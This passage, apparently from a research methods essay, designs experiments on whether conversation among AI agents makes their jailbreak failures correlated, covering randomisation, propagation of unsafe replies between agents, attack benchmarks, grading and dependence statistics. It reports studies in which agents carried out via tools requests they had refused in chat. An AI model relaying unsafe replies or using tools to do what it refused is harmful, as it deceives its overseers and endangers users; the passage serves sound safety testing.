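An observer who finds that the note is associated with a 40-point increase learns only the value of this ratio. The direct effect could be 40 points with no peer influence, or 20 points with β at 0.5. More data from the same kind of team would not distinguish these cases. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) proves the same thing for a more general model, in which people respond to their group's average behaviour. If everything that affects people directly is the same throughout their group, no amount of data on their behaviour can reveal how much they influence one another.

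The two explanations predict different results when only one agent reads the note. In that case, the equations give γ/(1 − β²) for the reader and βγ/(1 − β²) for its partner.

| Increase in failure rate | No peer influence (γ = 40 points, β = 0) | Strong peer influence (γ = 20 points, β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents read the note | 40 points each | 40 points each |
| Only A reads it: A's increase | 40 points | 27 points |
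| Only A reads it: B's increase | 0 points | 13 points |

Two-stage randomisation creates teams like these on purpose. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* describes the general method: researchers randomly assign each group a rule for allocating a treatment, then follow that rule to randomly choose which members receive it. Here, the first draw would decide whether neither, one or both members of a team read the note, and the second would pick the reader in one-reader teams. B's failure rate in teams where only A read the note, minus its rate in teams where nobody did, estimates the effect of conversation. Running the same assignment in teams that do not talk provides a check, because whether A read the note should not affect B's failure rate there.

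This method allows influence within a team but assumes there is none between teams. Software agents can easily break that assumption, as the supposedly separate runs in Wu and colleagues' study and the message board in the Hugging Face incident showed. One safeguard is to put a unique, harmless phrase in each team's documents and search for it in the other teams' contexts.

Random assignment also prevents the bias that arises when agents or their developers choose who works together. If developers pair agents that already handle requests alike, those agents will fail alike even if they never influence each other. *Endogenous Interference in Randomized Experiments* (2024) lists random peers and random shocks among the main ways to identify peer effects. The proposed experiment uses both by randomising the pairs and the note.

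(Manski also mentions asking people why they behaved as they did. The closest equivalent for agents is their written reasoning, which METR used, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment.)

### Testing propagation separately

The main experiment keeps the agents' replies apart, so it cannot measure propagation. A separate test would give an item to one randomly chosen agent and send only that agent's reply to the other through their usual channel. Researchers would record whether the second agent behaves unsafely.

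For comparison, researchers can send the second agent a safe reply to the same item, taken from another run and of similar length. If the agent behaves unsafely only after the unsafe reply, that reply caused the behavior. Researchers should also give the item directly to a copy of the second agent. Agents that refuse the item but act on another agent's unsafe reply are the clearest cases of propagation, because jailbreak transfer cannot explain them. With three or more agents, researchers can continue the test down the chain, beyond the single handover that Wu and colleagues studied.

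*MADBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on debating agents, divides an attack's effect on a group by its effect on a single agent. A ratio below one means that the group absorbed the attack, and a ratio above one means that the group amplified it. Two of the outcomes it covers are whether any honest agent reads a file that its task does not authorise, and whether any changes one. These are easy to check, but they become more likely as a group grows. If an attack reaches three agents directly and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, at least one fails 27% of the time. The ratio is then 2.7, even though the attack hasn't spread from one agent to another. Researchers should therefore compare a group that talks with a group of the same size that doesn't.

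### Several numbers of rounds

A single test after the conversation would not show when any change happened, so researchers can save copies of the agents before the conversation and after, say, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 rounds, then test them all later. Saving a copy does not disturb the conversation, so researchers can use the same team for every measurement. They also need copies of the solo teams at matching points.

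The early rounds need the most frequent testing. In *MADRA* (2025), a study of agents that debate whether a household robot should carry out a task, 95% of debates reached agreement within three rounds, and the agents' rejection of unsafe tasks rose sharply over the first two rounds. In the study by Sun and colleagues, much of the improvement also came early, and in Llama-3.1-8B a single task produced more than half of the improvement.

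Later rounds still matter, because shared assumptions might take weeks to build up. The direction of change may also depend on what the agents do in those rounds. Sun's agents did ordinary tasks and became safer. In *BLINDSPOT*, where agents faced hostile pressure, the rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 5% in one turn to 22% over the full task for GPT-4o, and from 12% to 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Part of that rise is due to the extra chances to fail. In the proposed test, each copy faces only one item, so a longer conversation doesn't give it more chances.

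Very long conversations create a different problem because they can make agents less capable. Hadeliya and colleagues found that by 100,000 tokens, some agents had lost more than half of their ability to complete even harmless tasks. An agent that can no longer follow instructions may also fail to carry out a harmful request, which would look like an improvement in safety.

### Finding where the effect resides

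If conversation changes how often the agents fail together, a reset test can show which part of the context causes the change. The weights are the same before and after, so the cause must be something still in the agents' context or something they can look up. For many agents, this includes stored notes, summaries or files that remain after a conversation ends.

| Saved copy | Conversation | Stored memory |
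|---|---|---|
| Complete | Kept | Kept |
| Conversation cleared | Removed | Kept |
| Memory cleared | Kept | Removed |
| Both cleared | Removed | Removed |

The tester first clears the conversation. If the extra overlap disappears, a new session is enough to remove it. If it remains, the tester clears the memory as well. Overlap that disappears only then must have been stored in memory and would persist across sessions. RedDebate's written lessons are an example of stored memory that changes how safely agents behave.

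Clearing only the memory is also worthwhile. An agent may write its main conclusions from the conversation into its notes, and either the conversation or the notes could then be enough to sustain the effect. Removing just one would appear to do nothing, even though both carry the effect.

Once both are gone, the agents should fail as often as they did in fresh contexts. If they don't, either something survived the reset, such as a file the team edited, or the provider has changed the model. The unchanged control pair would help tell these apart.

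### Choosing the items

Public benchmarks contain enough attack prompts for this test. For their study of identically trained models, Chang and colleagues took 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 1,240 plain harmful requests and 1,774 harmless requests from seven public sources, including HarmBench and StrongREJECT. They removed prompts that also appeared in the models' safety training. Outsiders can't do this for commercial models, whose training data are secret, so those models may have been trained on some of the public prompts and may refuse them too easily.

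If the models refuse nearly everything, the test needs items that have worked before, but selecting those introduces a bias. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing on each of 1,000 items, so one reply to each produces about 100 failures. If researchers retest only those 100 items, the model will fail on about 10 of them, although nothing about it has changed. A team that selected the items in fresh contexts and retested them after a conversation might wrongly conclude that the conversation had prevented about 90 failures.

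The remedy is to use some replies to select the items and collect new replies to measure every condition, including the fresh one. Chang and colleagues did this by choosing each model's most effective prompts from half of its replies and scoring that model on the other half. Researchers should also select items using both models, because items chosen only for breaking A would reveal little about B's own weaknesses.

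Each item needs several replies because a model may refuse once and comply the next time. Chang's team collected 20 and Angell and colleagues collected 10. Recording the share of replies that fail is better than recording whether any failed, because the second method makes rare failures look common. If each reply has a 10% chance of failure, at least one of ten will fail about 65% of the time.

A strict cut-off, by contrast, can understate transfer. Chang and colleagues called a prompt reliable if it broke a model at least 90% of the time. Even between two models built from the same pretrained model, only 75.0% of the prompts that were reliable on one were also reliable on the other, although the models' failure rates across all prompts had a correlation of 0.984. Many of the remaining prompts probably fell just below the cut-off on the second model.

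The test also needs harmless requests, because an agent that becomes suspicious of everything will refuse more attacks but be less useful. *BLINDSPOT* pairs its attacks with "safe twins", closely matched requests that the rules allow. If agents refuse more attacks after a conversation but treat the safe twins as before, they have become better at recognising harm, whereas refusing more of both means they have become more cautious in general. The agents in *MADRA* improved on both counts, rejecting more unsafe tasks and fewer safe ones as the debate went on.

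Including a few harmless tasks would help detect lost ability. With long padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused more harmful tasks, but its score on harmless ones also fell from about 80% to about 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

### Grading replies and actions

Graders should not know which history an agent had, which model it ran or how its partner replied. Removing labels may not be enough, because an agent that has been in a conversation may mention its partner. Software can replace such mentions with neutral words. Researchers can then ask graders to guess the condition for a sample of replies, to check whether they can still identify it.

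The grader should also be a person or a model outside the panel. Goel and colleagues found that model judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, so a judge from A's family could make A look safer than B.

Even a blind, outside grader can produce false joint failures. Chang and colleagues found that WildGuard, a model that labels refusals, missed many of them. It put the average failure rate at 52.8%, but a check against human labels lowered this to 27.8%. If two agents give nearly identical replies, the grader may mislabel both in the same way. Conversation tends to make agents' wording more alike, so these shared errors would increase in the same condition where researchers expect more joint failure.

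Human raters should therefore label a random sample of replies from every condition. Two of Chang's co-authors separately labelled 1,200 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts or which model had written each reply. They settled their disagreements before comparing their labels with the grader's. The gap in correlation between closely and distantly related models was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the grader's. The main finding still held, although the interval around the figure from human labels was wide.

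When agents use tools, software can check whether an agent opened a forbidden file or sent a payment. Bhardwaj and colleagues scored all their tasks with fixed rules instead of a model judge, which rules out shared misreadings of this kind.

Checking actions is necessary because an agent's words can be safer than its behaviour. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested models on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicts what it does with tools. In some cases, the model used tools to carry out 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. Hadeliya and colleagues also saw a few agents start a harmful task and refuse only later. A grader who read only the final message would count these agents as safe, even if they had already done some of the damage.

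### Containment

The agents should use simulated tools and invented data, and have no internet access or real passwords. These limits should apply during the conversation as well as the attack, since agents can misbehave before anyone attacks them. Each team needs its own storage. Each tested copy should run where it cannot write to the saved context or reach another copy, and deleting it afterwards keeps its reply from entering any later conversation.

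The people who design the conversations should not know which test items will follow, or they might choose topics that favour one outcome. Sealing the items also limits misuse. Chang and colleagues identified prompts in their published results by number and source and withheld the models' replies, which lets other researchers repeat the experiment without anyone circulating a new collection of successful attacks.

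### How closely staged conversations resemble deployment

Random assignment makes comparisons between interaction histories fair, but it doesn't ensure that those histories resemble those of deployed agents. A staged conversation may last an hour and concern invented documents, whereas deployed agents can build up months of notes about real customers and colleagues. A model might also recognise that the setting is artificial and behave more carefully.

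Researchers can easily reduce some differences between a test and real use by giving the agents real types of work and the same surrounding software that a company uses. That software can affect safety. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models inside scientific agent software with the same models on their own, and several large increases in successful attacks coincided with lower refusal rates. A test that connects two models through a bare chat window could therefore give the wrong failure rates for the product a company sells.

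With permission, and after removing private information, a company could take the logged contexts of two deployed agents at the same moment in the same project, load them into isolated copies of the agents and give each copy the same sealed items. This would measure deployment-time independence directly, in contexts that no laboratory would think to create. The company would also need fresh-context results for the same model versions, since it may have updated the models after saving the logs.

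Logs bring back the reflection problem, however, because nobody assigned those agents to each other or to their documents at random. If agents often failed together in logged contexts, researchers couldn't tell why. They could get some evidence by replacing the partner's messages in the copies with real messages of similar length from an unrelated project, separately doing the same with the shared documents, and seeing which change reduces the overlap more. They should avoid filler, because agreeable filler made Llama-3.3-70B much safer.

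These edits would probably understate a partner's influence. By the time the log is saved, the agent has written its own plans and notes in response to its partner, and those stay in the context after the partner's messages are removed. Removing the plans and notes too would leave little of the real history. Staged teams avoid this problem because researchers control the history from the start. It therefore makes sense to use staged teams to find the causes, and logged contexts to check whether the same amount of overlap occurs in real work.

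## How to analyse the results, with a worked example

The main quantity to report is excess joint failure: the number of items on which both models fail, minus the number that their own failure rates predict. If model A fails on F_A of T items and model B fails on F_B of them, then

excess = joint failures − (F_A × F_B) / T

Nogueira and colleagues subtracted the same product when they compared pairs of programs. The subtraction matters here because a long working context may make both models easier to break, and two models that each fail more often will fail together more often even if they are independent. The experiment measures how the excess left after the subtraction changes from one history to the next.

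A developer can't tell from the excess alone whether a system has become safer, so researchers should report it with each model's failure rate and the raw number of joint failures.

### Five hundred items and two models

In an invented example, researchers give models A and B the same 500 attack items under four of the five histories. Each history has 20 mixed teams, and each team faces 25 of the items. The example leaves out the fifth history, in which teams read another team's transcript, to keep it short.

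| | Fresh | Solo work | Shared documents | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items each model fails | 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Joint failures expected | 20 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Actual joint failures | 30 | 38 | 52 | 66 |
| Excess | 10 | 13.8 | 27.8 | 41.8 |
| P(B fails given A fails) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| At least one model fails | 170 | 182 | 168 | 154 |

In fresh contexts, the models fail together on 10 more items than independence predicts, but differences in item difficulty could explain this without any special shared weakness. For example, if each model failed on about 34% of the items in one half of the test and 6% in the other, we would expect 30 joint failures even if their failures were independent within each half.

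Solo work adds 8 joint failures, but 4.2 of them are expected from the higher failure rates alone. The remaining 3.8 are weak evidence of a closer link between the models. If the long context made each model 10% more likely to fail on every item, joint failures would rise by 21%, from 30 to 36.3, and the excess over the number expected by chance would rise from 10 to 12.1.

Each agent fails as often with shared documents as it did working alone, so all 14 of the additional joint failures are excess. The agents exchanged no messages, so if the difference is too large to be chance, the shared documents must have made them fail on more of the same items. The comparison doesn't show which documents did this or whether a different set would have the same effect.

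Conversation adds another 14. The documents alone can't explain this increase, because agents in both conditions read the same ones. But without the transcript teams, the researchers can't tell whether the peer's words or the live exchange caused it. They also can't tell from these totals whether A moved towards B's failures or B towards A's.

The change is bad for a developer who uses B as a backup but, compared with solo work, good for a developer who is harmed whenever either agent fails.

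An analyst who compared conversation only with fresh contexts would attribute the whole rise of 31.8 to conversation, more than twice its actual share. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) provides a real case. Eight copies of one model received short private briefs, discussed a budget for 30 rounds, and answered an unrelated personality questionnaire before and after. In two scenarios, their answers shifted by about 0.92 points more, summed over five traits, than those of copies that had the same briefs but never talked. Copies that spent the 30 rounds writing alone showed about three-quarters of that extra shift. The remaining difference between talking and writing alone was not statistically significant, so despite its title, the study doesn't show that contact with others adds anything to the effect of a long stretch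 of writing.

### What can distort the figures

Phi changes when failure rates change, even if the link between the two models' failures stays equally strong, so researchers should also report an odds ratio. This is the odds that B fails on the items A failed, divided by the odds that B fails on the other items. In fresh contexts it is (30/70) / (70/330), or about 2.0. *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables* explains that the odds ratio is above 1 exactly when joint failure is more common than independence predicts. If both failure rates fell from 20% to 5% and the odds ratio stayed at 2.0, phi would drop from 0.125 to about 0.04.

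In the example, the odds ratio rises from 2.0 to 2.3, 5.1 and 11.8, while phi rises from 0.13 to 0.16, 0.32 and 0.49. Although both rise at every step here, the two measures don't always move in the same direction.

All these measures also depend on which items are in the test. Suppose the researchers added 500 requests that both models always refuse. In fresh contexts the models would still fail together on 30 items, but the expected number would fall from 20 to 10, so the excess would double. The odds ratio would rise from 2.0 to 5.1, although neither model had changed. Nogueira and colleagues partly dealt with this by dropping 824 programming problems that were too hard for most models and 342 that were too easy.

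In the transfer test, researchers can control for item difficulty by using the same items under every history. Difficulty then adds roughly the same amount to each excess, so most of it cancels when they subtract one excess from another. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends this kind of analysis, in which researchers take the difference between conditions for each item.

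With only one reply per item, you can't tell chance failures from stable ones. Imagine two copies of a model that each have a 50% chance of failing on the same 200 items and never fail on the other 300. Each fails on about 100 items, and both fail on about 50. Phi is only 0.375, although the copies have the same weaknesses. Suppose a conversation then makes their behaviour more consistent, so that both always fail on 100 of those 200 items and never on the rest. Joint failures double to 100, although each copy fails as often as before and the two are no more alike.

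Researchers can distinguish chance failures from stable ones by collecting repeated replies. With ten replies from each agent to each item, they can estimate how often each agent fails on that item and count joint failures over all 100 pairings of replies, as Tieman and Markou did for wrong answers. The distinction matters to developers because asking again may produce a safe reply when a failure is due to chance but won't when it is stable.

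Very low or very high failure rates can hide dependence. If A fails on only one of 500 items and B fails on 100, there is a 20% chance that B also fails on A's item even if the models are independent, so no possible result could establish a link. *Rarity of microbial species* describes the same limit in studies of which microbes live together. It is even harder to detect that models share fewer failures than expected by chance. If each model fails on 10 items, independent models would have no failures in common about 82% of the time, so finding none would be weak evidence. At the other extreme, two models that each fail on 490 of the 500 items must fail together on at least 480, whether or not they are independent.

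The odds ratio is unreliable in such cases too. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran an additional test in which Grok 4.5 did the first part of each task and a Mistral model did the second. Grok failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks, and the Mistral model failed on all 33 as well. Since Grok never failed alone, the odds ratio would be infinite. The researchers applied a common correction, adding one-half to each of the four counts, which gives an odds ratio of about 1,490. Adding 1 instead would give about 750. They warn against comparing the 1,490 figure with those from their main tests.

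### Why the conversation is the unit of uncertainty

The 500 results for each history in the example come from only 20 teams. If two agents on one team agree early that urgent requests need no check, both may fail on many of their 25 items, while another team never raises the subject. Results from the same team therefore tend to be similar, so 25 of them carry less information than 25 results from separate teams.

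Conversations can go very differently even under the same conditions. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, groups of agents held three discussions for each of 36 combinations of topic, model and network type. Each discussion used a different random seed, which also set the agents' starting views. All three discussions ended in the same kind of final state, such as full consensus or a lasting split, in only 8 of the 36 combinations.

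The design effect measures how much information the resemblance costs. With m items per team and a correlation of r between results from the same team,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

For 25 items and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. Dividing 500 by 3.4 leaves the weight of about 147 independent results. (This is the formula for the effective number of independent voters, with items in place of voters.)

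The correction can change the conclusion. If the analyst treats all 500 results as independent, the difference of 14 joint failures between shared documents and conversation has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 27, which looks like an effect. A design effect of 3.4 widens the interval by a factor of √3.4, or about 1.8, so it runs from about −11 to 39. The result is then compatible with no effect, or with one more than twice as large as the estimate. These intervals treat the two histories as separate samples, and matching teams that faced the same 25 items could narrow them somewhat.

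More items per team help little. Doubling the items to 50 per team raises the design effect to 5.9, so 1,000 results would carry the weight of about 169 independent ones. Doubling the number of teams instead would give 1,000 results the weight of about 294. If the correlation is 0.1, results from 20 teams can never carry the weight of more than 200 independent ones, however many items each team faces. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the same advice for classroom trials, where the number of classes usually matters more than the number of students in each. Repeated replies to one item don't help either, since they all come from the same team.

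The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and researchers would have to estimate the real one from a pilot study. Zheng and colleagues found correlations between −0.079 and 0.129 among the eight agents in a run, which gives a design effect of up to 1.91. But they measured shifts in questionnaire answers, so jailbreak failures could be more strongly or more weakly correlated.

Analysts should calculate the expected number of joint failures from the overall failure rates for that history, then add up each team's contribution to the excess. Suppose that after conversation the agents in ten teams become careless and each fail on 40% of items, while those in the other ten become careful and each fail on 4%. Within every team, the two agents fail independently. Over all 500 items they fail together about 40 times, but the expected number based on their overall failure rate of 22% is only 24.2. An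 analyst who calculated the expected number separately for each team would find no excess and miss the sort of convergence that conversation might cause.

Once each team has a single figure, a permutation test can compare histories without assuming that items are independent. The analyst reassigns the history labels among whole teams in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. A very small study can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold on this test. Zheng and colleagues had only three runs per condition for some models, and six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways. The most extreme result and its mirror image make up 2 of those 20, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.10. With 20 matched pairs of teams, swapping labels within pairs gives more than a million possible reassignments.

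The usual alternative is a standard error that allows for clustering, but it tends to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that models express, cites about 50 clusters as the customary minimum. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

(Studies with many pairs of models have a similar problem, because the pairs overlap. Each of Tieman and Markou's 38 models belongs to 37 of the 703 pairs, so they calculated their intervals by resampling models instead of pairs.)

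### A preregistered test of sharing a model

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, by Bhardwaj and colleagues, illustrates these choices with real data. Before collecting the main results, they recorded their hypotheses, sample sizes and main measure. The measure was Kendall's tau, which for two pass-or-fail results is exactly twice the excess joint-failure rate. They also recorded that they would consider their thesis unsupported if two copies of a model showed no clear dependence, or if dependence did not fall when the second agent ran another company's model.

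One agent did the first part of a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or screening a customer against a watchlist, then handed the task to a second agent. The first agent always ran Mistral Small. The second ran Mistral Small, Ministral 8B (a smaller model from the same company) or Google's Gemma 3 12B.

| 6,000 tasks per condition | Same model | Ministral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
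| First agent fails | 39.4% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Second agent fails | 37.2% | 50.8% | 36.9% |
| Both fail, expected | 14.6% | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| Both fail, actual | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
| Excess (percentage points) | 21.6 | 18.2 | 19.1 |
| Phi | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Odds ratio | 784 | 131 | 107 |

The result was consistent with the thesis, as the excess was 2.5 percentage points lower with Gemma than with two copies of Mistral Small (95% interval 1.9 to 3.1). Bhardwaj and colleagues had also predicted that the excess would fall further when the second model came from a different company, but they found no further fall.

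The Ministral column shows why one figure is not enough. By every measure of dependence, Ministral's failures were less closely tied to the first agent's than those of a second copy of Mistral Small. But Ministral failed on more tasks, so both agents failed together more often. A developer who looked only at raw joint failure would wrongly conclude that using a different model had made the agents more alike. Whether Ministral or Gemma was more independent depends on the measure. Phi was lower with Ministral, while the odds ratio was slightly lower with Gemma, though that difference was not statistically significant.

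After noticing this conflict, the researchers gave the odds ratio priority over the measure they had registered. Choosing a measure after seeing the data makes false findings more likely, but they disclosed the change and reported all five measures. By all five, sharing a model increased dependence. The change affects only the comparison between companies, which used one model from each company and so can't support general advice about vendors.

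The size of the excess is harder to interpret. Even with Gemma, the agents failed together more than twice as often as expected. Agents that received the same tasks separately also showed strong dependence, so the handover can't explain all of the excess. Some types of task may have been hard for all three models. Ministral is also weaker than Mistral Small, so the swap changed the second agent's ability as well as its identity. To separate these effects, researchers would need two different models with equal failure rates.

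The study had two other weaknesses that the transfer test can avoid. Each condition used its own random set of tasks, and the conditions ran one after another. The transfer test can use the same items for every history and run the histories in mixed order.

### A reliability bound that assumes no particular dependence

Developers sometimes estimate a system's reliability by multiplying its agents' success rates, which is valid only if the agents are independent. If two agents tend to fail together and every agent must succeed, this estimate is too pessimistic. If one agent is a backup for the other, the equivalent estimate multiplies their failure rates, and it is too optimistic because both fail together more often than that product.

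One way to avoid assuming independence is to work out the worst case that the measured success rates allow. If two agents each succeed on 80% of tasks, each fails on 20%, so their failures can cover at most 40% of tasks and both must succeed on at least 60%. If four agents each succeed on 75% of tasks, their failures could fall on four separate quarters of the tasks, so there may be no task on which all four succeed.

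Bhardwaj and colleagues get a more useful guarantee by also measuring how often agents succeed together. Four agents have 16 possible patterns of success and failure. Software finds the probabilities for those patterns that make all four agents succeed least often while still fitting the measured rates, allowing for sampling error.

They applied this to four copies of one model on 717 tasks. The success rates of single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of 24.6% on the share of tasks where all four succeed. Adding the rates for groups of three raised the bound to 41.2%. All four actually succeeded on 53.3% of tasks. Groups of three help because pairwise rates don't determine the rate for the whole group, as Chen's example with three models showed.

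Fitting a standard statistical model to the pairwise correlations would give a tighter bound, but possibly a false one. The researchers constructed two cases with three agents in which all the single and pairwise rates were identical, but all three agents succeeded on 39.2% of tasks in one case and 33.0% in the other. The standard model matched the first case, and its 95% lower bound was correct about 95% of the time. In the second case, the bound was correct in 36% of simulations with 250 tasks but only 1% with 2,000, because more data made it converge on the wrong value.

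The worst-case method is most useful for larger groups that nobody has tested as a whole, because a team that has run all its agents together can count how often they all succeed. The same calculation could instead find the highest possible joint failure rate, which would be a ceiling on how often every backup fails at once. But a bound holds only for the model versions, tasks and arrangement that produced the data, so one calculated from fresh contexts does not apply to the same agents after a conversation. The method also assumes that tasks are independent draws. This was nearly true in the study, where the largest design effect was 1.15, but it would not be true if each conversation affected 25 items.

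### What would count as erosion

Before seeing the results, researchers should decide how they will interpret them, including one main comparison and the smallest change that would matter in practice. For the claim that conversation reduces independence, the main comparison is the excess in mixed teams after conversation minus the excess after shared documents. Suppose the researchers set the smallest change that would matter at 10 joint failures per 500 items.

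| Change in excess per 500 items | Reading |
|---|---|
| Estimate of at least 10, with the whole 95% interval above 0 | Conversation erodes independence |
| Whole interval below 10 | No erosion large enough to matter |
| Anything else | Inconclusive |

A result therefore counts against erosion only if it is not statistically significant and its interval also excludes a change of 10 or more.

For a result in the first row to be reliable, the odds ratio should also rise, and the increase should remain when human labels replace the automatic grader's. The result is inconclusive, whatever the interval, if the control pair that stayed in fresh contexts also changed or if the models fail so rarely that a few items decide the outcome. Showing that conversation removes the benefit of mixing models would also require the excess in mixed teams to move close to the level in same-model teams.

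Researchers can apply the same kind of rule to the changes the other views predict, such as a rise after shared documents or a fall after solo work. A finding from one pair of models applies only to that pair until researchers replicate it with other pairs.

By these rules, the invented example is inconclusive. B's failure rate on the items A failed was 0.47 with shared documents and 0.60 with conversation, but the interval for the change in excess runs from −11 to 39, which includes zero. If the true change were 14 and the correlation within teams were 0.1, researchers would need about 125 teams per history, instead of 20, to have an 80% chance of getting an interval entirely above zero.
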